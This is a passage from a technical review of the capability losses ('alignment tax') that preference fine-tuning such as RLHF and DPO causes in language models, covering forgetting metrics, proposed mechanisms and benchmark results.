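Reporting each test's before and after scores separately avoids most of these problems. Researchers who also need an average should explain its weights. Averaging by test gives a set of 100 questions the same influence as a set of 10,000, while pooling all the questions lets the largest set dominate. In Yuan's study, accuracy changed by −0.55 points on extraction, −3.52 on tool calling and −30.16 on routing, so the average of −11.4 is not close to the change on any of the three tests.

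### Lost and gained items

A single test's accuracy is itself an average, and it can hide changes in both directions. Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters especially for knowledge, because learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the two models question by question. Each question has one of four outcomes:

| | Correct after training | Wrong after training |
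|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | Retention | Forgetting (a lost item) |
| **Wrong before** | Backward transfer (a gained item) | Non-acquisition |

Their two basic measures are shares of the whole test:

forgetting = lost items / all items

backward transfer = gained items / all items

The change in overall accuracy is backward transfer (the share of questions that go from wrong to right) minus forgetting (the share that go from right to wrong). If 100 of 1,000 questions go from right to wrong and 90 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, although 19% of the results have changed.

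The same counts add detail to Yuan's small changes. Over eight runs, each model answered 1,280 extraction questions in total, of which DPO lost 22 and gained 15. In tool calling it lost 45 and gained none, though the lack of gains is unsurprising because only two questions could improve. The 45 losses involved 17 different questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 losses. In 35 cases the model chose the right tool but wrote the wrong stock symbol, which is far easier for a developer to act on than a drop of 3.52 points.

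### The correction for guessing

On multiple-choice tests, some lost items were never known. The model guessed correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens, assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. For each correct guess there should then be k − 1 wrong ones, so:

share correct by luck = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

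At 80% accuracy with four options, the model gets 20% of the questions wrong. A third as many, about 6.7%, should be lucky guesses, which leaves 73.3% that it really knew. This last figure is also the most it could forget, and Harmon and colleagues report such a ceiling beside each result. To estimate the losses due to chance, they multiply the lucky share by the error rate after training:

chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

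adjusted forgetting = forgetting − chance forgetting, or zero if the result is negative

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%. Chance forgetting is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points. If the model lost 10% of the questions and gained none, adjusted forgetting is 10 − 2 = 8 points. Harmon and colleagues, however, give "only about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from their printed formula. The version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the formula and the 6%. Anyone who applies the method should therefore calculate from the formula and not calibrate against the example.

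The example also assumes that the model gained no questions. If it had gained 5% of the questions, it would have had to lose 15% for accuracy to fall by 10 points, and adjusted forgetting would be 13 points.

The correction for backward transfer has its own formula but equals the correction for losses. The adjustment therefore subtracts the same amount from losses and gains, so the difference between them doesn't change unless one reaches zero.

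The method makes two assumptions that are doubtful for real models. It assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among all the options, but a model that can rule out two of four options will guess correctly half the time, so the formula underestimates how often it is right by chance. It also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. After light training, a model may well repeat its earlier guess, in which case chance causes fewer losses than the formula predicts.

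Even if both assumptions hold, the formula can subtract too little. It applies the error rate for the whole test to the lucky guesses, although a question that the model had to guess before training will often still need a guess afterwards. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions guesses on 26.7% of them. If the same model takes the test twice and guesses afresh each time, it will be right the first time and wrong the second on 5% of all questions. The formula removes only 1.3 points, so an unchanged model would appear to have forgotten 3.7% of the test.

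Harmon and colleagues checked their measure against another one in the 2026 version. They counted only questions that a model answered consistently right or consistently wrong in pairs of repeated runs, both before and after training. The results correlated closely with adjusted forgetting, which supports comparisons between models more than it supports the exact size of any loss. Researchers can also measure the background rate directly by running the starting checkpoint twice with the same sampling settings and counting the items that change.

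### Findings from almost 30 model pairs

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 pairs of models on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 smaller tests. An appendix to the 2026 version lists 18 benchmarks, including six additional mathematics sets. They call a loss of 10 to 20 points moderate and a smaller loss low. The table shows adjusted overall results for six models, as percentages of the questions.

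| Model | Training after the baseline | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Further pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | Reasoning training from a base model | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| s1.1 7B | Reasoning training on a small dataset | 7.7 | 9.1 |
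| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning training on a large code dataset | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Llama 3.1 Instruct is the clearest example of losses and gains offsetting each other in a net score. Its overall gain was less than 1 point, but it lost more than a tenth of the questions and gained more than a tenth. In mathematics, it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. In the culture category, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%, though this category has only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

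Most losses were low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Instruction tuning and reasoning training improved mathematics and logic the most. Reasoning training on small datasets changed little outside mathematics. Results from training on large datasets varied widely, but models trained only on mathematics or code tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised and reinforcement learning in this group, though the models also differed in their data and starting points.

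Some of the changes may come from noise or differences in prompting. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Harmon and colleagues suspect had hardly changed from its starting model, still lost 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. In many pairs, the prompt changed along with the model, because base models received worked examples and their instruction-tuned versions did not. Harmon and colleagues accept that a model may still have the knowledge needed for a lost question but no longer produce it in the test.

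The study is less informative about preference fine-tuning. It mostly covers instruction and reasoning training, along with further pretraining, and none of its pairs isolates a preference stage. The Llama result, for example, combines the effects of everything Meta did between the base model and the finished assistant.

Harmon and colleagues also tested whether model merging reduces forgetting. Merging takes a weighted average of the parameters from before and after training to try to keep the strengths of both. It failed for two of three 7-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5 Coder got worse when merged with its base model, and merging OpenThinker3 with its starting model produced a model that often repeated itself endlessly instead of answering. The third model, OpenThinker, improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

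The difference may lie in how far training had moved the parameters. The 2026 version measures the size of this change relative to the original parameters. The change was 87% for Qwen2.5 Coder, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 1.8% for OpenThinker. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Harmon and colleagues merged only two checkpoints at a time, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more. Lin and colleagues had found averaging effective against losses from RLHF. The two results are compatible if RLHF moves a model's parameters as little as OpenThinker's training did.

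## How can training improve its target and lower accuracy elsewhere?

RLHF and DPO both include a term that discourages drift from a reference model, but the term applies only to the training prompts. Preference fine-tuning can therefore work as designed and still damage abilities that aren't needed for those prompts. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

### What the two formulas constrain

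Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out both formulas. RLHF adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

J(θ) = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The average runs over prompts x from the training set D and answers y that the model in training generates. The reward model's score is r(x, y). The probability of the answer is π_θ(y|x) under the model in training and π_ref(y|x) under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and the average of the logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the KL divergence.

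DPO minimises

L(θ) = − average of log σ( β × Δ )

Δ = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The average is over recorded triples from D, each with a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the Bradley-Terry curve again, and Δ is the preference margin (Yuan's version averaged over tokens and halved the result). At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

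Neither formula includes prompts outside D. If two trained models behave identically on every prompt in D, but one can no longer translate French, both get the same J and the same DPO loss. Translation is protected only indirectly. The network uses many of the same parameters for chat and translation, so keeping its chat answers stable tends to keep its other behavior stable too. This may be why Ouyang and colleagues recovered only part of InstructGPT's lost performance with a KL penalty a hundred times stronger.

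DPO constrains the model even less than RLHF does. The RLHF penalty applies to whatever the model writes in reply to a training prompt, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of two recorded answers. If the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the difference is 5. If they are −10 and −15, the difference and the loss are the same, although the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less probable.

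### Interference through shared parameters

A short calculation gives the basic account of damage to another task. Let L be the model's loss on an unrelated task, such as translation, and let δ be the change that preference fine-tuning makes to the starting checkpoint's parameters θ₀. For a small δ,

L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g is the slope of the translation loss in each parameter. The matrix H holds its second derivatives, which measure curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. If earlier training brought the model close to the best parameters for translation, the slope there is nearly zero and the middle term vanishes:

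rise in translation loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Take a model with two parameters, where H = diag(10, 1), so the loss curves ten times as sharply in the first parameter as in the second. An update δ = (0.1, 0.3) raises the loss by

½ × (10 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.3²) = ½ × (0.10 + 0.09) = 0.095

The first parameter moved a third as far as the second but caused slightly more of the increase in loss. An update of (0.3, 0.1) has the same length but raises the loss by 0.455, almost five times as much. The total distance that parameters move therefore poorly predicts how much the loss will rise.

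Halving the original update to (0.05, 0.15) cuts the damage to a quarter, about 0.024. If the gain on the target is proportional to the update, half of that gain remains. This is one reason to expect that stopping early, or averaging the parameters from before and after training, will reduce the damage by a larger fraction than the gain.

The same algebra shows how a KL penalty can fail to prevent the damage. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) uses the approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitively the model's output probabilities respond to a change. In preference fine-tuning, the penalty depends on F for the training prompts, while the damage depends on H for translation. An update along a direction that matters little for chat but a great deal for translation would add almost nothing to the penalty.

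Each assumption behind the calculation can fail. Earlier training optimised a mixture of tasks, so the checkpoint may not be at its best for translation, in which case the slope g may not be zero. With g = (0, −0.5), the same update changes the translation loss by −0.15 + 0.095 = −0.055, so translation improves. With g = (0, +0.5), the loss rises by 0.245, and halving the update leaves 40% of that increase, compared with 25% when g is zero.

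The approximation also holds only for small updates, so it is unlikely to describe a change as large as the 87% that Harmon and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5 Coder. The gain on the target is rarely linear either. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows, so the first half of an update may well bring more than half of the gain. Finally, changes in loss don't always match changes in accuracy. A model can become less confident in a hundred correct answers without changing any of them, or get several narrowly correct answers wrong after a tiny rise in loss.

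### Lower probability for the preferred answer

DPO can make preferred answers less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. For example, developers might train a model to prefer one way of refusing an unsafe request over another.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" (preferred) | 50% | 20% |
| "I won't discuss that" (rejected) | 40% | 2% |
| "Sure, here is how" | 10% | 78% |

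The preferred answer was 1.25 times as probable as the rejected one before training and is ten times as probable after training. This change lowered the DPO loss, but the model now usually complies.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports this kind of failure in experiments where training a model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. The paper attributes this to pairs whose two answers are very similar, as scored from the model's internal representations. Intuitively, lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of a preferred answer that relies on the same features. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the failure, which is good evidence for the proposed cause. However, the failure was in the behaviour that training targeted. It shows that DPO loss can fall while a model gets worse on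 familiar prompts, but not how much this shift in probability lowers accuracy on unrelated tasks.

A related mechanism, the squeezing effect, comes from the arithmetic of probabilities. Suppose the model has four possible continuations, and training is meant to lower only the probability of D, the rejected one. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

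| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D could lose only one percentage point, yet A gained more than eight, mostly from B and C. The gradient that lowers D raises the score of every other continuation in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable one increases its lead. DPO also raises the preferred answer, but the side effects on the scores cancel only while the two answers share all their preceding words, because once they diverge, the model predicts from two different contexts.

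According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), this effect makes the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers fall together and makes the model more likely to repeat itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) likewise describes probability falling for every answer except the one the model is most confident in. For models that process images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that were already improbable. A pair with an easy negative adds little to the loss, but the gradient from the rejected answer can remain disproportionately large.

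Repetition would lower scores on almost any test with free-form answers, so squeezing could plausibly reach tasks outside the preference data.

### Preference pairs that do more damage

If easy negatives are harmful, training without them should preserve more of the model's abilities. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, provide a relevant experiment. They divided HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, into five equal groups, and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each with DPO. They repeated this for three features of the pairs:

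- The reference margin is the preferred answer's average log-probability per token under the starting model, minus the same average for the rejected answer. Values far from zero count as risky, and positive values count three times as much as negative ones.
- The length difference is the number of tokens by which the answers differ.
- The text similarity measures how much distinctive vocabulary a pair shares with general benchmark questions.

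The table shows how many points each model lost on average across five tests of knowledge, instruction following, scientific reasoning, programming and arithmetic.

| Group | By reference margin | By length difference | By text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

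Training on the pairs with extreme reference margins did by far the most damage. It also produced the smallest gain in accuracy at ranking held-out preference pairs, 1.75 points compared with at least 3.33 for the other groups. This fits the squeezing explanation, because a large positive margin often means that the rejected answer was already improbable. However, the experiment did not measure squeezing, and the group also includes pairs for which the starting model strongly favoured the rejected answer.

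Answer length affects the DPO margin because the margin sums changes in log-probability over all tokens. If the log-probability of every token in both answers rises by 0.01, a 300-token preferred answer gains 3 and a 100-token rejected answer gains 1. The margin grows by 2 even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better.

Text similarity between the training pairs and general tasks did not predict forgetting, although Kim and colleagues argue that more similar pairs should interfere more with those tasks because the pairs' gradients change the same parameters. The gain on the target was smaller for more similar pairs, falling from 3.80 points in the least similar group to 1.67 in the most similar.

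Their method, BALIGN, combines the three scores and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. On the harmlessness data, Llama lost 5.42 points after training on all the pairs, 1.08 after training on a random 5%, and 0.93 after training on BALIGN's 5%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from using less data, which is consistent with the curvature account if fewer pairs meant a smaller update. Selection made more difference to the target, accuracy at ranking preference pairs, which rose by 10.82 points with BALIGN and 7.00 with the random subset. Selection also had a clearer advantage in limiting losses for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the corresponding figures were 1.49, 0.70 and 0.13 points. The tables give no error estimates, so the smaller differences may be chance.

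### Training on the model's own answers

PPO and GRPO learn from answers the model has just written, which is called on-policy training. SFT and standard DPO learn from a fixed set of recorded answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training causes less forgetting because it changes the model less, as measured by KL divergence.

"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares SFT with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The GRPO reward depended only on whether an answer was right, with no KL penalty. The study trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task. It measured forgetting with six tests of existing abilities, including HellaSwag and a programming test. With GRPO, scores on these tests stayed almost unchanged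 as the model improved on the new task. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial losses on these tests, and the losses were largest when the new task was mathematics.

An invented example shows why the source of the training answers could matter. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer in common wording 30% of the time, and the right answer in rare wording 10% of the time. If training keeps only the model's own right answers, the two wordings then have probabilities of 75% and 25%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is ln(1 / 0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. SFT on labels that all use the rare wording also makes the model always right, but the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30.

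Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model if the set of possible models is convex. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition. The theorem also concerns the divergence of the trained model from the original, while the best predictor in their experiments was the divergence of the original from the trained model.

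A controlled test used a small network that could classify both handwritten digits and clothing. The network was fine-tuned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even digit accepted as a correct answer for an even image, and then tested on clothing. A curve based on KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The figure for the language models was 71%.

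These are correlations, but the researchers could also intervene directly in the small network. They calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least KL divergence, then trained the network on them with SFT. It forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, which supports the idea that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model learns than on the training algorithm. Nobody can calculate such labels for open-ended language tasks, so the researchers could run this test only on the small network.

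The results of the same experiment don't fit the curvature account well. The researchers measured parameter changes weighted by Fisher information for the old task, which is closely related to ½ δᵀHδ, and this measure explained only 58% of the variation. Either the updates were too large for the approximation, or the Fisher weights approximated the true curvature poorly.

Shenfeld and colleagues cite concurrent work by Lai and colleagues, who also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but attributed this to learning from wrong answers. To test whether wrong answers or the source of the answers explained the advantage, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from recorded right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. On this task, the source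 of the answers mattered more than the use of wrong ones.

The result suggests that DPO on recorded answers may cause more forgetting than on-policy methods, but SimPO lacks a reference model, and having one might have limited the drift. On-policy training can also reduce accuracy, as with InstructGPT's PPO model, which learned from its own answers under a KL penalty and still scored 14 points below the SFT model on SQuAD. One possible reason is that a reward model can keep giving higher scores as the model drifts, whereas a right-or-wrong reward cannot increase once every answer is right. Harmon and colleagues, who compared published models instead of controlled runs, found no systematic difference between supervised and reinforcement learning.

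### Overlap between the target and other abilities

A single KL figure can indicate how much a model will forget, but not which tasks will suffer. Young offers a theory that could. It assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in the space of its internal activations. Training shifts the activations by some amount δ, and the KL penalty limits the length of that shift to a budget B. The effect on a capability then depends on the angle α between its direction and the safety direction. If the capability changes by ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

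ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as cos² α, where α is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. If α is 120°, cos α is −0.5 and the tax rate is 0.25. A shift of one unit along the safety direction then lowers the capability by half a unit. A shift of the same length at right angles to the capability direction avoids this loss and can still achieve √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the maximum safety gain.

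The tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked, but it can't forecast a loss on its own because squaring cos α removes its sign. At 60°, cos α is +0.5 and the rate is again 0.25, yet the same shift along the safety direction now raises the capability by half a unit. Young describes complete overlap as an unavoidable trade-off, but by the formula an angle of zero means that safety and capability rise together.

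The theory also attributes overlap partly to the tasks themselves and partly to the model having to fit many features into limited space. The second part should shrink in models with larger internal representations, so Young suggests plotting each task's loss against model size. A loss that levels off would suggest a real conflict between the task and the target.

Young shows that several earlier findings fit this geometry, but does not count them as evidence, because many other theories would fit them too. Methods that remove the overlap come closer to testing it. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) project the safety gradients so that the updates should not affect general abilities. They report better safety with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, programming or instruction following, although Young describes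 their losses as generally small, with mathematics and coding as exceptions.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, using the loss on reference data as a proxy for benchmark accuracy, which is hard to optimise directly. The method restricts updates whose first-order effect would be to raise this loss. This controls the gᵀδ term from the earlier calculation but not the curvature term, so large updates can still raise the loss.

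### Abrupt changes as β varies

Both the curvature account and Young's geometry suggest that damage grows smoothly with the size of the update. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a less orderly pattern. Pollanen trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at 13 values of β and tested them on 14 short probes. A probe's score is the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favours the right answer. The table shows part of the results for Mistral-7B.

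| β | Logic (3 probes) | Output format (4 probes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | +4.44 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | −0.62 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | −1.11 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | −1.00 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | −0.90 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | −1.09 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −1.24 |

Pollanen emphasises the narrow band around β = 0.01 where the logic score turns positive, and compares it to a phase transition. The evidence for that band is weak, with only three probes and one training run per value of β. In five runs at β = 0.006, logic scores had a standard deviation of about 0.13, and the highest logic score in the table is only 0.16. The format score falls by much more between the two smallest values of β. The other two models showed no such band, though some of their other scores changed with β.

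It is also unclear what β was changing. In the usual reading, a larger β holds the model closer to the reference, but Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to satisfy preferences. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, explains why neither reading is reliable. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin has size

β × σ(−β × Δ)

The pull on the model starts at β/2, so the model hardly moves when β is very small. When β is large, the pull starts strong but fades while the margin is still small. At a fixed learning rate, the model therefore moves furthest at an intermediate β. In Kruzhilov's runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and barely rose at the smallest values.

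If Pollanen's smallest β also left Mistral almost unchanged, the format score of +4.44 may be close to the untrained model's score. Most of the loss would then appear as soon as training meaningfully changed the model. This is uncertain because Kruzhilov's main runs used plain gradient descent, while Pollanen used the AdamW optimiser, which partly hides the effect. Probe scores for the untrained models and measurements of KL divergence at each β would help settle this.

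Pollanen also tested whether damage persists. One set of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 more at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 for the first set and −0.12 for the second, which also did worse on format. Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β causes losses that remain after β is reduced. But the second set trained for twice as long, and without a third set that spent all 400 steps at 0.01, the extra training could explain the difference. A loss that remains after 200 steps is also not necessarily irreversible. *Capability Traps in DPO*, a summary on the ICML conference's website of what appears to be the same project, reports lasting damage to mathematics and formatting, rather than to logic and formatting.

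The preference margin can be a poor way to choose a model. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score across the 13 values of β was −0.91. But Pollanen describes this model's logic as frozen, so the correlation shows a consistent direction, not a large loss. For Mistral, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was highest at β = 0.02. Pollanen calls the logic score at that setting strongly negative, but the paper's table gives −0.02.

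### Predicting which tasks will suffer

Only two of these accounts could predict which tasks are vulnerable before training. In the curvature account, they are the tasks whose loss has high curvature along the planned update, and in Young's theory, they are the tasks whose directions oppose the target's. The other accounts identify risky training data or settings, or estimate total forgetting.

| Account | What it could identify in advance | Most direct intervention |
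|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Vulnerable tasks, given estimates of H and the update | Training on less data, which may also change other things |
| Overlap of directions | Vulnerable tasks, given the angles and their signs | Projecting safety gradients away from general abilities |
| Likelihood displacement | Pairs with very similar answers | Removing those pairs, with refusals as the outcome |
| Squeezing | Pairs with an improbable rejected answer | Training on groups of pairs sorted by reference margin, an indirect test |
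| KL divergence on the new task | Total forgetting, once training has begun | Choosing labels with the least divergence, in a small network |
| Sensitivity to β | Settings that need closer testing | Varying β directly in three models |

None of these interventions tests a forecast for individual tasks. To test one, researchers would have to estimate the directions or curvatures from the starting checkpoint and rank the tasks by expected loss before training the model, then compare the ranking with the measured losses. Testing the model again with only half of the update applied would help distinguish the two accounts. If the update is small, half of it would produce half of the full rise in a task's loss if the effect is purely linear, and a quarter if it is purely quadratic.

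## How large are the measured losses, and which methods reduce them?

Published measurements of capability change range from a slight gain for GPT-4 on exam questions to an 18-point fall for InstructGPT on SQuAD. The models, training data and tests all differed, so these figures don't measure the same thing. The more useful questions are which abilities fell after which kind of training, and how much of the intended gain a developer would have to give up to protect them.

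### Early results that disagreed

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported a different pattern from the losses OpenAI published for InstructGPT the same year. Among models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, RLHF lowered the small models' accuracy on standard language benchmarks. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt contained no worked examples and did about as well as before when worked examples were included.

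The alignment tax does not always disappear as models grow. InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and still lost a good deal in translation and reading. Bai and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, trivia and a test of predicting a passage's last word, and did not test translation.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found almost no change. On the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. This suggests that RLHF did little harm to the knowledge such exams test, but multiple-choice questions are a poor test of writing, translation or long answers.

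Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked scores during training. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on recorded chatbot conversations. Starting from this SFT model avoided the baseline problem in the InstructGPT comparison. They then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

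As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A researcher who tested only common sense, and only early in the run, would therefore have reported a benefit from RLHF.

In an appendix comparing training methods, Lin and colleagues find that rejection sampling balances reward and retained ability better than DPO does. They caution that the comparison is unfair to DPO, which does not directly optimise the reward they measured.

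### A wider set of tests

*CapTrack* made much broader measurements on newer models. It took seven finished assistants from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained each one further on legal or medical data. The training used instruction tuning (SFT on written answers), DPO, or instruction tuning followed by DPO. The instruction data had 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist domain, and the preference data had 126,000 pairs, 40% of them specialist.

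They drew on 28 benchmarks and sorted the results into three groups:

- What a model can do under good prompting, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and answering questions in several languages.
- What it does by default, such as how readily it refuses and how long its answers are.
- How well it carries out instructions, such as producing a required format, calling tools, and keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

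The average relative change was −2.43% after DPO and −12.66% after instruction tuning. These averages include measures such as answer length, which a developer may want to change, so they are not average losses of accuracy.

The table gives examples from the legal training. Each figure is a relative change in percent, averaged over the models in a family.

| Measure | Instruction tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
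| Knowledge and skills | −4.3 (Llama), −11.3 (Gemma) | Largely unchanged |
| Reasoning | −8.2 (Llama) | −1.2 (Llama) |
| Tests in other languages | Up to −29.4 (Llama) | About −9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 (Llama), −39.3 (Gemma) | Up to −6.7 |

The most notable loss under DPO was on multilingual tests, which consisted of school arithmetic problems in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and German, and reading questions in six languages. The losses occurred mainly in the Llama and Qwen models, while Gemma was largely unaffected. DPO also reduced the Llama models' refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1%.

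A developer could easily miss such a loss. After training on legal data, the largest model, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. That fall is relative, so a starting score of 75% would have dropped by about 12 points. The researchers do not specify which training method they used, so this result is evidence about further training in general and cannot be counted against DPO.

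### Is DPO really gentler?

The DPO and instruction-tuning runs used different datasets and learning rates, either of which could explain the difference in forgetting. CapTrack therefore ran a control in which both methods had the same number of examples, domain mixture, learning rate and effective batch size. DPO's average loss in the control was 2.71%, close to its original 2.43%.

This makes dataset size and learning rate unlikely explanations, but the control matched only the amount and subject of the data, not the answers. Instruction tuning teaches the model to reproduce particular answers, which may have been shorter or more uniform than the model's own. A stricter test would train one copy by imitation on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs. It is also unclear whether the DPO objective was standard, as the paper describes it, because the listed settings include a coefficient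 that usually adds an imitation term.

The legal results are evidence against the explanation that DPO forgot less because it learned less. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, relative gains across the seven models averaged about 4.3% for DPO and 2.3% for instruction tuning, and DPO had the larger gain in five of them. The medical results are less clear. On a test of classifying causal claims in medical abstracts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 45% of its score after DPO and gained 34% after instruction tuning. When a judge compared answers to patients' questions, models trained with DPO beat their starting versions 69% to 89% of the time, and models trained only on instructions did so 9% to 42% of the time, but the DPO data included preferences about this kind of answer.

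A model can lose accuracy on other tasks without improving on the target task. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's LegalBench score changed by less than 1% under all three training procedures, so whichever procedure caused its multilingual loss produced almost no gain on that benchmark.

The order of training also matters. After instruction tuning, the Llama models' score for following instructions was 13.5% below that of the original assistants. When the researchers then applied DPO, the deficit shrank to 1.7%. The preference stage therefore produced a gain of about 14% over the checkpoint where it began, even though the whole procedure caused a small loss. The share of important points that the answers covered rose even more, from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. The researchers warn that such a recovery may be superficial, for instance if the model pads its answers.

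A smaller experiment used GRPO to train one model from each family on about 41,000 legal examples, with a reward model for legal answers. The average loss was about 4%, but Llama lost more than this in following instructions and producing the required format.

Model size did not consistently predict forgetting in these experiments. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite the right source, but the other measures showed no steady trend with size. Model family was a better predictor. Qwen models were generally stable apart from their multilingual losses, while Llama and Gemma models changed more in reasoning and default behaviour. Some of this difference may come from the use of relative changes, which make models with higher starting scores look more stable. The models' developers had also trained them in different and partly undisclosed ways.

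The researchers tested each trained model three times and averaged the results. These tests don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

### A smaller preference set and a very large gain

A method that prevents forgetting should bring a model's other scores back towards those of its starting checkpoint, but Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a more surprising result in *DEFT*. They trained Llama3-8B on a version of the helpfulness and harmlessness data that included answers written by ChatGPT, and compared DPO starting from an SFT model with a variant that used only 5% of the data.

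To choose the 5%, they calculated how often each token appeared in preferred answers and subtracted how often it appeared in rejected ones. A token that made up 0.3% of the preferred text and 0.1% of the rejected text would have a difference of +0.2 percentage points. They multiplied each difference by the model's average log-probability for that token and added the results. They kept the examples with the lowest totals, because a low total meant that the model gave little probability to the tokens that distinguished preferred answers. They also added this total to the training objective, to push the model towards tokens typical of preferred answers.

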